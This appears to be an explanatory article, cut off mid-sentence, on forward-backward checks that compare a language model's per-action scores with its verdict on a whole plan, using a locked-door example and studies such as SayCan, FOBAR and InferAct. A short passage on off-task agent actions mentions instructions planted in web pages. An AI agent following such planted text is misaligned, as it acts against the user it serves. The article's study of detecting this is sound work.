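# Checking a language model's step-by-step action scores against its own verdict on the whole plan

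## Plans, step scores and whole-plan verdicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write plans. A user describes a situation and a goal in ordinary words, and the model replies with a list of actions. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) surveys this practice in web navigation, autonomous driving, Minecraft and travel planning. A developer can also ask the same model to judge a single action, which gives a *step score*, or to judge whether the chosen actions together achieve the goal, which gives a *whole-plan verdict*. A step score may be a probability, a rating or a yes or no. A *forward-backward check* collects the step scores, then the whole-plan verdict, and treats a contradiction between them as a sign of error.

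### What makes a plan valid

The vocabulary for plans goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote in 1971. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) still presents a simplified form of STRIPS. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

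Their running example is a person at home behind a locked door, without the keys, who wants to be outside with the keys. If the keys hang on a hook by the door, four actions are enough to describe the situation:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get keys | inside, keys on hook | holding keys | keys on hook |
| Unlock door | inside, holding keys, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
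| Hang up keys | inside, holding keys | keys on hook | holding keys |
| Leave | inside, door unlocked | outside | inside |

Carrying out an action $a$ in a state $s$ produces a new state by adding the facts that $a$ makes true to $s$, then removing those it makes false.

$$s' = (s \cup \text{add}(a)) \setminus \text{del}(a)$$

A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. "Get keys, unlock door, leave" is valid. Getting the keys is possible at the start and meets the only remaining precondition for unlocking the door. Unlocking the door then makes it possible to leave, and the person ends up outside, holding the keys.

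Swapping two actions gives "unlock door, get keys, leave". Each action is reasonable on its own, and a working plan contains the same three, but this plan fails at the first action because the person doesn't have the keys yet. Adding an action to the correct order gives "get keys, unlock door, hang up keys, leave". Every action is now possible when its turn comes, and hanging up the keys even looks tidy, since the door is already open. But the person ends up on the doorstep without the keys, so the goal fails. Both plans fail because of how their actions fit together, which is easy to miss when looking at the actions one at a time.

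A program can find such faults mechanically. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) reduces the job to counting. For each precondition of each action, and each part of the goal, the program checks whether the fact was true at the start and counts how many times earlier actions added and deleted it. In the plan with the detour to the hook, "holding keys" is false at the start, one action adds it and one deletes it, so it is false at the end. This check takes a single pass through the plan, but finding a plan is much harder. Aiello and Georgievski explain that even deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

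An *external validator* is a program, simulator or real environment that tests a plan without relying on the model's judgement. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning in natural language, includes one. Its validator matches each action the model wrote to the nearest action in a formal description of the problem, simulates the matched actions in order, and tests whether the final state meets the goal. This requires somebody to supply a correct formal description. Classical planning, the standard setting for such descriptions, assumes that the starting state is fully known, that each action has exactly one outcome and that only the plan's actions change anything, so it does not cover a lock that jams unexpectedly.

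### Getting a judgement out of a language model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given everything before it. A developer who wants a judgement has to get it from those probabilities or from the text the model writes.

The most direct way is to take the probability of the text itself. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula for an answer $\hat a$ made of $L$ tokens, where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is whatever reasoning the model wrote before the answer:

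$$\text{Conf}(\hat a) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(\hat a_t \mid x, r, \hat a_{<t})$$

If the three tokens of an action have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the action's score is their product, 0.36. Longer descriptions tend to score lower because there are more probabilities to multiply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore use the geometric mean, which does not depend on length and is about 0.71 for the same three tokens. Cao and colleagues use text probability for planning itself, defining the model's plan as the action sequence to which it gives the highest probability from the starting state.

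Text probability, though, measures how likely the model is to write these words at this point. That is related to whether the action is good, but it isn't the same thing. "Hang up the keys" and "return the keys to their hook" describe the same action but will usually get different scores. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

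Their remedy is to turn the judgement into a question with fixed answers. The prompt repeats the original question, shows a proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gives to the "True" option is its score, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Since some probability always leaks to other words, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, rescale it:

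$$\hat c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the score is 0.75. The same format gives a step score when the proposed answer is a single action, and a whole-plan verdict when it is the full list of actions. Kadavath and colleagues caution that a model judging its own work typically has no explicit indication of whether it or someone else wrote the text.

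A developer can also ask the model to state a probability. Kim and Kang prompt the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and it writes both. This works with any chatbot, including the many commercial ones whose developers don't release token probabilities. But the model generates the stated probability as text, and Matta and colleagues point out that taking it at face value assumes the model can accurately inspect its own state and put what it finds into well-calibrated words. If a model is *calibrated*, about 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right.

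Developers have some reason to be wary of mixing these methods. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that researchers shouldn't conflate what a model answers when prompted with what its text probabilities imply. Pasternak (2026) suggests in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* that text probability is something like a person's speech production and prompting something like comprehension, so neither is the one true measure. Both works are about grammar and word choice, so applying them to plans is a guess. Still, if the step scores come from text probability and the whole-plan verdict comes from a true-or-false question, a mismatch could come from the difference in methods rather than from the plan.

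### The check in three moves

The forward move goes through the plan from the start and gets a score for each action. For the plan with the detour to the hook, the model might give 0.95 to getting the keys, 0.9 to unlocking the door, 0.7 to hanging up the keys and 0.95 to leaving. If the developer counts any score above 0.5 as approval, all four actions pass.

In the backward move, the developer shows the model the starting situation, the goal and the four chosen actions, and asks whether the person will be outside with the keys once all four are done. Suppose the model answers no.

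Finally, the developer compares the step scores with the verdict on the whole plan. Here the model has endorsed every action but rejected the result, which warns the developer of a conflict. The step scores alone would have looked fine, and a "no" without them would not have shown whether the model had ever judged the plan favourably. For a plan of $n$ actions, the procedure takes $n+1$ judgements, or fewer if the model scores several actions in one reply.

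The pairing of "forward" and "backward" comes from work on word problems. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) have a model produce candidate answers (forward reasoning) and then test each one (backward verification). In the version closest to plan checking, they add the candidate answer to the facts in the question and ask the model to judge, true or false, whether they are all consistent. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead hide a number in the question. One of their examples is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that sum to 69. To test the candidate 21, they blank out the 69, tell the model that the answer is 21 and ask for the missing number. The model gets 69, which matches the original question. The candidate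 23 fails this test because it leads to 75.

That example has an advantage over plan checks because its backward result can be compared with a fixed number, the 69 printed in the question. A forward-backward check on a plan only compares the model's own judgements with each other.

This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Many everyday goals, such as getting a toddler and two suitcases to the airport by noon, have no formal description that a validator could use to check a plan, and trying the plan out may be slow, expensive or impossible to undo. A separate program could be trained to judge plans, but Weng and colleagues object that such verifiers need a lot of human labelling. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the general case for checking consistency when the truth can't be established. For example, a model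 that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, we know before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

### Consistency, correctness and majority voting

For a forward-backward check, *self-consistency* means agreement between a model's answers to logically connected questions. This is close to what *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls logical consistency, which includes a model not contradicting itself across different questions. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no commonly agreed definition of consistency in the research they reviewed, and some of the definitions contradict each other.

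A better-known method is also called self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked a model the same question many times, let it reason differently each time and kept the most frequent final answer. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still use the term for this majority vote. The vote compares repeated answers to one question, whereas a forward-backward check compares answers to different questions about one plan. The difference matters in the odd-number problem, where 24 of 40 sampled solutions ended in 23 and 16 in the correct answer, 21. The vote picks the wrong number, and it took a differently posed question to expose the error.

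A model can show either kind of agreement and still be wrong. One that said yes to everything would never contradict itself, because it would approve every action and every plan, including the invalid ones. Matta and colleagues describe a similar problem with calibration. A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones. Real models can also repeat the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every one of a batch of samples. The counterpart in plan checking is a *shared error*, a mistaken belief that affects both the step scores and the whole-plan verdict, so that they agree but are both wrong.

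A plan can fail even when every action has the result the model predicted. In the system from *As Expected?* (2026), the model predicts what it will observe after each action, and the system compares the prediction with what the environment returns. The paper warns that a match does not guarantee a correct strategy or prevent irreversible errors. The person who hung up the keys could pass this test at every action, because the keys went onto the hook and the door opened as expected, and still fail to achieve the goal.

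The whole-plan verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes an invalid plan, as when the model's answer is that the detour to the hook still leaves the person outside with the keys. A *false rejection* fails a valid plan, perhaps because the model doesn't account for the person getting the keys before unlocking the door. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes how both errors can arise when a model reviews its own work. The model may fault a sound output on a criterion it didn't use to produce it. It may also pass a flawed one because the review ignores a requirement that the model observed before. After a false acceptance, someone may carry out a plan that fails, while a false rejection discards a plan that would have worked and may put a worse one in its place. To count either error, a developer needs another source, such as an external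 validator, to establish which plans are valid.

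## How a model scores a single action

Suppose the person behind the locked door has just taken the keys off the hook, and a developer wants to know whether unlocking the door is a good next action. The prompt must contain the goal (being outside with the keys), the current state (inside, holding the keys, with the door locked), the history (taking the keys off the hook) and the candidate action (unlocking the door). The model's reply is the step score.

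If the model has already written a full plan, the developer scores its actions in order and can reject any below a threshold. If there is no plan yet, the developer scores several candidates for the same position, adds the best one to the history, and repeats this for the next position. When this plan is complete, the developer asks the model for its verdict on the whole plan.

The state is usually the hardest of these to supply. A robot can observe the state after each action, but when nobody has carried out the plan, the model has to work out the state from the effects of the earlier actions. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, tested seven models on this in five classical planning domains. Given a starting state and a sequence of actions, GPT-4 Turbo described the resulting state correctly 69% of the time, and the next best model, Llama 3, did so 39% of the time.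 Average success fell by 80% between sequences of one action and sequences of seven. One model placed a ball in the robot's grip and in a room at the same time, and another left a door locked after an action had unlocked it. These models are old now, but the score for the seventh action can still only be as good as the model's idea of what the first six did. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by having a conventional planning program track the state and list the possible actions, so a small trained model only had to rank them.

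### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, an early system that chose actions by scoring them, for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan therefore restricts the choice to a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and gives each skill two numbers.

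The first is a text probability. The language model, Google's PaLM, reads the instruction and the skills chosen so far, and SayCan looks up how probable each skill's description is as the next line of the plan. The second number comes from a separate network that estimates, from the robot's camera image, whether the robot would succeed at the skill from where it is now. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward is then the probability of success. For an instruction $i$, a state $s$ and a skill with description $\ell$, SayCan multiplies the two:

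$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell) \;\propto\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)$$

The multiplication assumes that a failed skill does nothing to carry out the instruction, and that a successful one helps carry it out with probability $p(\ell \mid i)$. The second assumption treats the probability of the words as the probability that this is the right skill.

The spilled drink example, with invented numbers and no sponge in view, shows how the formula is used to choose between two skills. The language model gives 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge", since picking it up is closer to what the user wants. For the picking skills, SayCan rescales the network's raw output so that 0.2 or less becomes 0 and 0.5 or more becomes 1. If the raw output for picking up the sponge is 0.23, its feasibility is (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1. Suppose the feasibility of finding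 a sponge is 0.9.

| Skill | Language model | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The robot goes looking for a sponge, whereas the language model alone would have had it try to grasp when nothing was there. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt and scores the whole list again from the robot's new position. It repeats this until "done" scores highest.

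Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. A plan counted as correct if at least two of three people approved it. SayCan planned correctly for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% when it used the language model's score alone. The gap was widest on eleven instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned correctly for 64% of these, compared with 18% when it used the language model's score alone.

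SayCan multiplies the language model's score for a step by a feasibility estimate that comes from outside the model, so the product only partly reflects the model's judgement. The language model's score also has the weaknesses of text probability. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled skill name, or "a" where "an" belonged, could distort the scores.

SayCan also never prompts the language model for a verdict on whether the skills chosen so far, taken together, do what the user asked. It detects that the job is finished by scoring "done" against the other skills, with the feasibility of "done" fixed at 0.1. On the fifteen longest instructions, 73% of the plans were correct, and most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing only one of two requested objects.

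### Averaging several verdicts

A more recent approach lets the model reason about the action before judging it. In the system from Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, an agent in a simulated household proposes 16 candidate actions at every step, each with a written rationale. A second model, the verifier, reads the instruction, the actions so far, the current camera image and one candidate with its rationale. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or no on whether the action is correct. It does this five times per candidate, and the system takes the average:

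$$\sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m, \qquad v_m = 1 \text{ for yes},\ 0 \text{ for no}$$

With $M = 5$, a candidate with four yeses and one no scores 0.8. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score. The average estimates how often the verifier would answer yes after reasoning, whereas P(True) is a probability read directly from the model's output. The estimate requires 96 model calls per action, which take 8 seconds when run in parallel, compared with 3 seconds for a single call.

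The most important result for a forward-backward check is that an ordinary model, used as the verifier without special training, didn't help the agent in tests by Singhi and colleagues. On LangR, a benchmark of household instructions with unfamiliar wordings and combinations, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with the verifier and 65% without it. On another benchmark, EB-ALFRED, it succeeded 44% of the time either way. The verifier apparently couldn't pick out correct actions even when they were available. On LangR, a set of ten candidates contained at least one correct action 89% of the time, according to OpenAI's o3 model, which served as judge.

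Singhi and colleagues changed that by training the verifier. They had o3 plant mistakes in successful runs, such as the wrong object, the wrong destination or a violated precondition, and explain each one. A verifier trained on these examples raised success to 71% on LangR and 49% on EB-ALFRED. The models had only three or four billion parameters, and a stronger one might judge well without training. Still, a developer who asks a model to review its own actions without this training shouldn't assume that the scores are very informative.

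### Stated confidence at each step

The step score that takes the least compute is a number that the agent writes next to each action. Researchers usually test these scores with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly picked success has a higher score than a randomly picked failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models state a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step while answering difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. The AUROC averaged 0.85 at the final step, but it was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Their explanation is that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly switched to a different approach at least once in 87% of runs.

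One of those questions asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 over its first four searches. The fourth search, which combined the clues, led it to Francis L. Bartels, and it finished with the right answer and a confidence of 95. Stopping the run at 55 would have lost that answer. A plan written in advance can't change direction like this, so its early scores may be less misleading, but Li and colleagues didn't test such plans.

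It is possible to train an agent to state better numbers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model to state, with every action, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training then rewarded each stated confidence $c$ according to the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

An agent that states 0.9 and fails earns 0.19, and one that states 0.3 and fails earns 0.91. An agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. On recorded runs from two text-based game environments and a simulated web shop, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 after training. Formatting problems may partly explain the low starting values. In one web shop test, the untrained model wrote a readable number only 8% of the time, and the system filled in 0.5 for the rest.

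Much of the improvement also has little to do with the quality of the actions. A formula that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in both game environments, presumably because long attempts tend to fail. After Hathidara controlled for those two factors, the trained scores still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained scores were close to chance. In live runs, the trained agent's scores predicted from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task, which a step score would have to do to find a faulty action.

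Asking a model for its confidence at each step does not reliably beat asking once. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with actual success on two sets of robot tasks. On kitchen tasks, confidence given for each step of the reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.25 with success, compared with 0.22 for a single overall confidence. On tasks that involved rearranging blocks and bowls on a table, the correlations were 0.16 for step-by-step confidence and 0.33 for overall confidence. A small network trained on past successes and failures, combined with a measure of how familiar the task was, did better on both sets, at 0.45 and 0.64.

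### Scorers trained to predict success

Some developers train a separate model to do the scoring, often called a *process reward model* because it rewards the steps of a process rather than only its result. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines one part of its score, the "promise" of an action, with a standard quantity from reinforcement learning:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then continue with } \pi \,\right]$$

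$r$ is the reward at the end of the task, and $\pi$ is the agent that chooses all later actions. If $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $Q$ is the probability that the task succeeds after this action. The other part of the score, "progress", is meant to capture how consecutive steps depend on each other.

An action's score also depends on $\pi$, the policy that chooses the actions after it. Getting the keys has high promise for someone who will then unlock the door and leave, but the same action in the same state has low promise for someone who always hangs the keys back up before going out.

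Training such a scorer normally takes many labelled or simulated runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids this by deriving step scores from two versions of one language model, before and after reinforcement learning. On five agent benchmarks, these scores consistently did better than scores based on the model's confidence.

### Five questions that a step score can answer

The scorers so far don't all measure the same thing, and calling an action "correct" obscures some of the differences. Singhi and colleagues give three examples of actions that deserve a "no". In one, an agent tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it, which is impossible. In another, it picks up a sponge when the user wanted a sports object. In the third, the user wants a book moved to a "large comfortable lounging spot", meaning the sofa, and the agent looks for an armchair, which is possible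 and clearly related to the request but still wrong.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a more lenient test to agents that operate a computer. An action is *aligned* if the agent does it to serve the user's instruction (not, for instance, one planted in a web page), it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and someone could reasonably see it as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly. An aligned action may be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, provided it is a genuine attempt. For example, looking for the keys in a coat pocket is aligned even though they are on the hook.

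The distinctions show up when a developer asks about a single action. Take "hang up keys" in the plan from the previous section, once the door is unlocked and the goal is still to be outside with the keys:

| Question | Answer for "hang up keys" |
|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Yes, the person is inside and holding the keys. |
| Is it relevant? | Yes, the keys are part of the goal. |
| Is it on task? | Doubtful. It looks like tidying up, but it doesn't help anyone leave with the keys. |
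| Is it correct? | No, it undoes something the goal requires. |
| Is it likely to lead to success? | That depends on what comes next. If the person takes the keys again before leaving, nothing is lost. |

SayCan's feasibility network addresses the first question, and its language model addresses something close to the second. Ning and colleagues address the third, Singhi and colleagues the fourth, and *AgentPRM* and Hathidara the fifth. If the answer to the third question is yes for every action, a developer learns that the agent is trying. Those answers can be correct even if the model's verdict that the whole plan fails is also correct.

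These questions also differ in how well anyone can check the answers. Given a formal description, a program can determine whether an action is possible. The same question can still be difficult for a language model. When Hirsch and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo a state and four actions and asked which one was possible, it chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For whether an action is "on task", the best available reference is human judgment. Ning and colleagues had three annotators label 2,264 actions and found near-perfect agreement between them. Their best detector found 77% of the misaligned actions, and 90% of the actions it flagged were misaligned.

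"Correct" is the hardest of the five to define. Hathidara argues that it is ill-defined for long tasks, because many routes can lead to the goal and several actions may be right at the same point. Success has the clearest label, but that label applies to the whole attempt, so every action in the attempt gets the same label, including the useless ones.

A model that is good at single actions can still make bad plans. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write both complete plans and short continuations of one to three actions, and another model judged the results. GPT-4o got 58% of the continuations right but only 20% of the complete plans, while GPT-5 got 77% and 75%. All twelve models did worse on complete plans, which were also harder in a comparison on 300 matched problems.

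### What makes step scores go up and down

If step scores mainly tracked whether an attempt was heading for success, actions in successful attempts would score clearly higher than actions in failed ones. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true for a *decision model*, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. They used it to score the actions of an agent learning household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. For each action, they asked the model whether the action had made progress towards completing the task.

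The kind of action explained 39% of the variance in the scores, and the attempt's outcome explained 7%. Before any training, opening something scored 0.40 on average, taking an object 0.37 and looking around 0.09. An action that had no effect scored just as low in successful attempts as in failed ones. The 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between a single score and the outcome, even though the decision model's input contained the complete log of the attempt, including the later steps and a final line stating whether the task had succeeded. A scorer that has to judge an action before anyone knows the outcome would presumably do worse.

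This suited Fan and colleagues, who wanted scores that credit useful actions even in failed attempts, because an agent can learn from those actions. Adding the scores to a standard training method raised success in familiar rooms from 66% to 90%. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict whether a plan will work, because a high score mostly means that the action is of a kind that tends to help. A plan made up of such actions can score high at every step and still leave out something essential.

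Comparing scores across kinds of action can even favor the wrong action. In a simulated web shop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and going back to the search page scored 0.47. Yet no attempt can succeed without a purchase. When Fan and colleagues rewarded actions for scoring above the overall average, the agent began to buy less. They fixed this by comparing each action only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another.

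Averaging the scores over a whole attempt may recover some of the lost information. In the ALFWorld data, a failed attempt almost never had a higher average score than the median successful one. But the decision model could read the outcome, so this is weak evidence that average scores can predict it. The measurements also come from the first 25 rounds of a single training run with a small agent, so the 39% and 7% may not hold for other scorers or tasks.

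## How the model is asked whether the actions achieve the goal

A plan can score well at every step and still leave out something essential, so in the backward half of the check the model is asked about the chosen actions together. The simplest question is whether they achieve the goal. Researchers have also hidden part of the problem and had the model recover it, shown the model the actions without the goal and had it guess the goal, and split the goal into smaller goals to see how many the actions meet.

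### Asking directly

For the direct question, the prompt contains the starting situation, the goal and the full list of actions. The model returns a yes or no, or a probability. For the person behind the locked door, the prompt could be:

> You are inside. The front door is locked and the keys hang on a hook beside it. You take the keys, unlock the door, hang the keys back up and leave. Are you now outside with the keys? Answer yes or no.

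It helps to ask the model about the final state. If asked whether the plan is sensible, the model may well answer yes, because a hook is a sensible place for keys.

While an agent is still working, "no" can mean that it has failed or just that it hasn't finished. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) handles this in household tasks by asking whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, whether it is making correct progress. In *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), the model that chooses the actions also judges whether the current goal is completed, misaligned or blocked, and the answer determines what the agent works on next.

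The direct question is easy to write and needs only one call to the model. But the prompt puts the goal next to a plan the model wrote to meet it. The model may say yes because the plan looks like a reply to the request, without working out what the actions would lead to. The other three questions make it harder for the model to answer this way.

### Recovering a hidden part of the problem

If an answer is right, it should be possible to work backwards from it to the facts in the question. Weng and colleagues turned this into a score for answers to word problems. The model first rewrites the question and a candidate answer as a statement. A program then hides one number in the question, and the model uses the statement to work out what the number was. This is repeated for every number in the question, with several samples each time. The score counts the successes:

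$$\text{Score}(y) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{LLM}_p(X - f_r + f_y) = f_r\,\right]$$

$X$ is the question, $f_r$ is the hidden fact and $f_y$ is the statement with the candidate answer. $R$ is the number of facts to hide and $P$ is the number of samples for each. The bracket counts as 1 if the model recovers the fact and 0 otherwise.

In one example from Weng and colleagues, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The candidate answers are 2 and 18, which comes from adding instead of subtracting. The model is then given each answer with Jackie's 10 hidden and has to recover the hidden number. The answer 2 gives 8 + 2 = 10, while 18 gives 26. The model recovered the 10 four times from the answer 2 and once, by mistake, from the answer 18, so 2 scored higher, by four points to one. Weng and colleagues take several samples because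 a single attempt often leaves the candidates tied.

The hidden fact also has to affect the answer. Another question from Weng and colleagues gives Dana's working hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday and asks what she earned at the weekend. Nobody can recover the Friday hours from her weekend pay, even if the answer is correct. They therefore hide each number in turn instead of picking one at random.

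Adding the backward score raised a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. When the same model already used majority voting, it raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%. A weaker model's accuracy barely changed, from 13.8% to 13.9%.

Jiang and colleagues combined the backward score with the majority vote in a method called FOBAR. The forward probability $P_F$ of an answer is its share of the votes. The backward probability $P_B$ is its share of all the successful recoveries, with a tiny constant added so that no answer gets exactly zero. FOBAR then multiplies them:

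$$P(\hat A) \;\propto\; P_F(\hat A)^{\alpha}\; P_B(\hat A)^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary majority voting, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the backward score counts. Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the square root of the product of the two scores.

For the problem of the three odd numbers, Jiang and colleagues sampled ten backward solutions for each candidate answer. All ten solutions for the correct answer, 21, recovered the 69, but none did for 23, which had won the vote.

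| Answer | Forward | Backward | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16/40 = 0.4 | about 1 | 0.63 |
| 23 | 24/40 = 0.6 | about 0.000000001 | 0.00002 |

After rescaling, 21 has more than 99.99% of the probability. Because FOBAR multiplies the two scores, an answer that scores very badly in one direction has almost no chance, whatever its score in the other. Across six sets of maths problems and three OpenAI models, the combination was more accurate than majority voting. But FOBAR returns only the winning answer, so its output doesn't show that the vote and the backward test favoured different answers, which would count as a warning in a forward-backward check.

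A high backward score supports an answer when the model is recovering the facts of the question, but it can count against the answer when the model is recovering a separate worked example. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ReFeri, which scores an answer by how probable it is given the worked examples in the prompt. It then subtracts a backward term, which measures how much the answer helps a model reconstruct one of those examples. If it helps a lot, the answer may be copying the example's surface patterns instead of dealing with the new question. Using ReFeri to choose among five of GPT-4o's answers gave an average accuracy of 71.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for choosing at random. The method needs token probabilities, so a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, computed both scores.

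For a plan, the hidden part could be a piece of the goal:

> Someone at home behind a locked door wants to be outside with a certain object. They take the keys off a hook, unlock the door, hang the keys back up and leave. If this achieves their goal, which object did they want to have with them?

The model outputs the missing word, and a program compares it with the original. A model that follows the actions should answer that the person is carrying nothing. One that follows them less closely will say "the keys", because no other portable object appears in the story, and the plan will wrongly pass. A number like 69 is much harder to guess from context. Jiang and colleagues deal with a version of this problem in a puzzle about the last letters of names. They hide the name "Erika" and ask the model to choose between it and "Dqhjz", so that the model can tell which one fits only by using the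 candidate answer.

Hiding the starting state is another option. The system in *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting* (2025) generates an inverse for each action and checks whether the inverse actions would restore the original state. Its success rate was on average 16.3% higher than that of earlier planning methods based on language models. For the locked door, this check would catch the plan that unlocks the door before getting the keys. Undoing that plan means coming in, hanging up the keys and then locking the door, which is impossible once the keys are on the hook. But the plan with the detour to the hook would pass, because undoing it means coming in, taking the keys, locking the door and hanging the keys up, which restores the starting state. The check can therefore show that the actions are consistent with one another without showing that they lead to the goal.

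### Hidden landmarks in navigation

*DV-VLN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the hidden-fact test to actions. Its agent follows written directions through scans of real buildings, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model uses text descriptions of each view to choose where to go. At each point, the model samples several candidate moves. If they are all the same, the agent makes that move. Otherwise, the model answers two kinds of question about each candidate.

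The first is whether the candidate is the correct next move, true or false. For the second, a program hides a landmark in the directions, such as "bathroom", and the model has to recover it on the assumption that the agent makes this move. Each kind of question has several samples, and the candidate's score is the total number of successes:

$$S(k) = S_{\text{true-false}}(k) + S_{\text{masked}}(k)$$

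Suppose the directions are to walk past the sofa and stop at the bathroom door, and the agent can either go on towards the sofa or turn right to the bathroom door. With three samples per question and two hidden landmarks, the scores might be:

| Candidate | "True" answers | Landmarks recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to the sofa | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 |
| Turn right to the bathroom door | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 |

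The agent turns right, although the model's answer in two of three samples was that this was wrong. The landmark questions can contribute six points and the true-or-false question only three, so the direct judgement matters less when the directions mention more landmarks.

In a test on 90 routes, the agent succeeded 40% of the time when it followed the majority of the sampled moves. Adding only the true-or-false question raised this to 42%, adding only the landmark question to 44%, and adding both to 52%. The separate gains amount to about two and four routes, so the combined gain of about eleven is more convincing.

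However, both questions are about a single next move. In a forward-backward check, both of the resulting scores would count as step scores, and DV-VLN adds them together. It does not test whether the whole route ends in the right place.

### Guessing the task from the actions

InferAct, a system built by Fang and colleagues, checks in two stages whether an agent is doing what the user asked. First, the model receives the agent's actions and what the agent observed after each one, but not the user's instruction, and describes the task the agent seems to be working on. Then the model receives this inferred task, the actions and the user's instruction, and judges whether completing the inferred task would also fulfil the instruction.

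For the locked door, the first prompt could be:

> Someone takes the keys off a hook, unlocks the front door, hangs the keys back up and goes out. What were they trying to do?

A plausible answer is "go out and leave the keys at home". The second prompt would then be:

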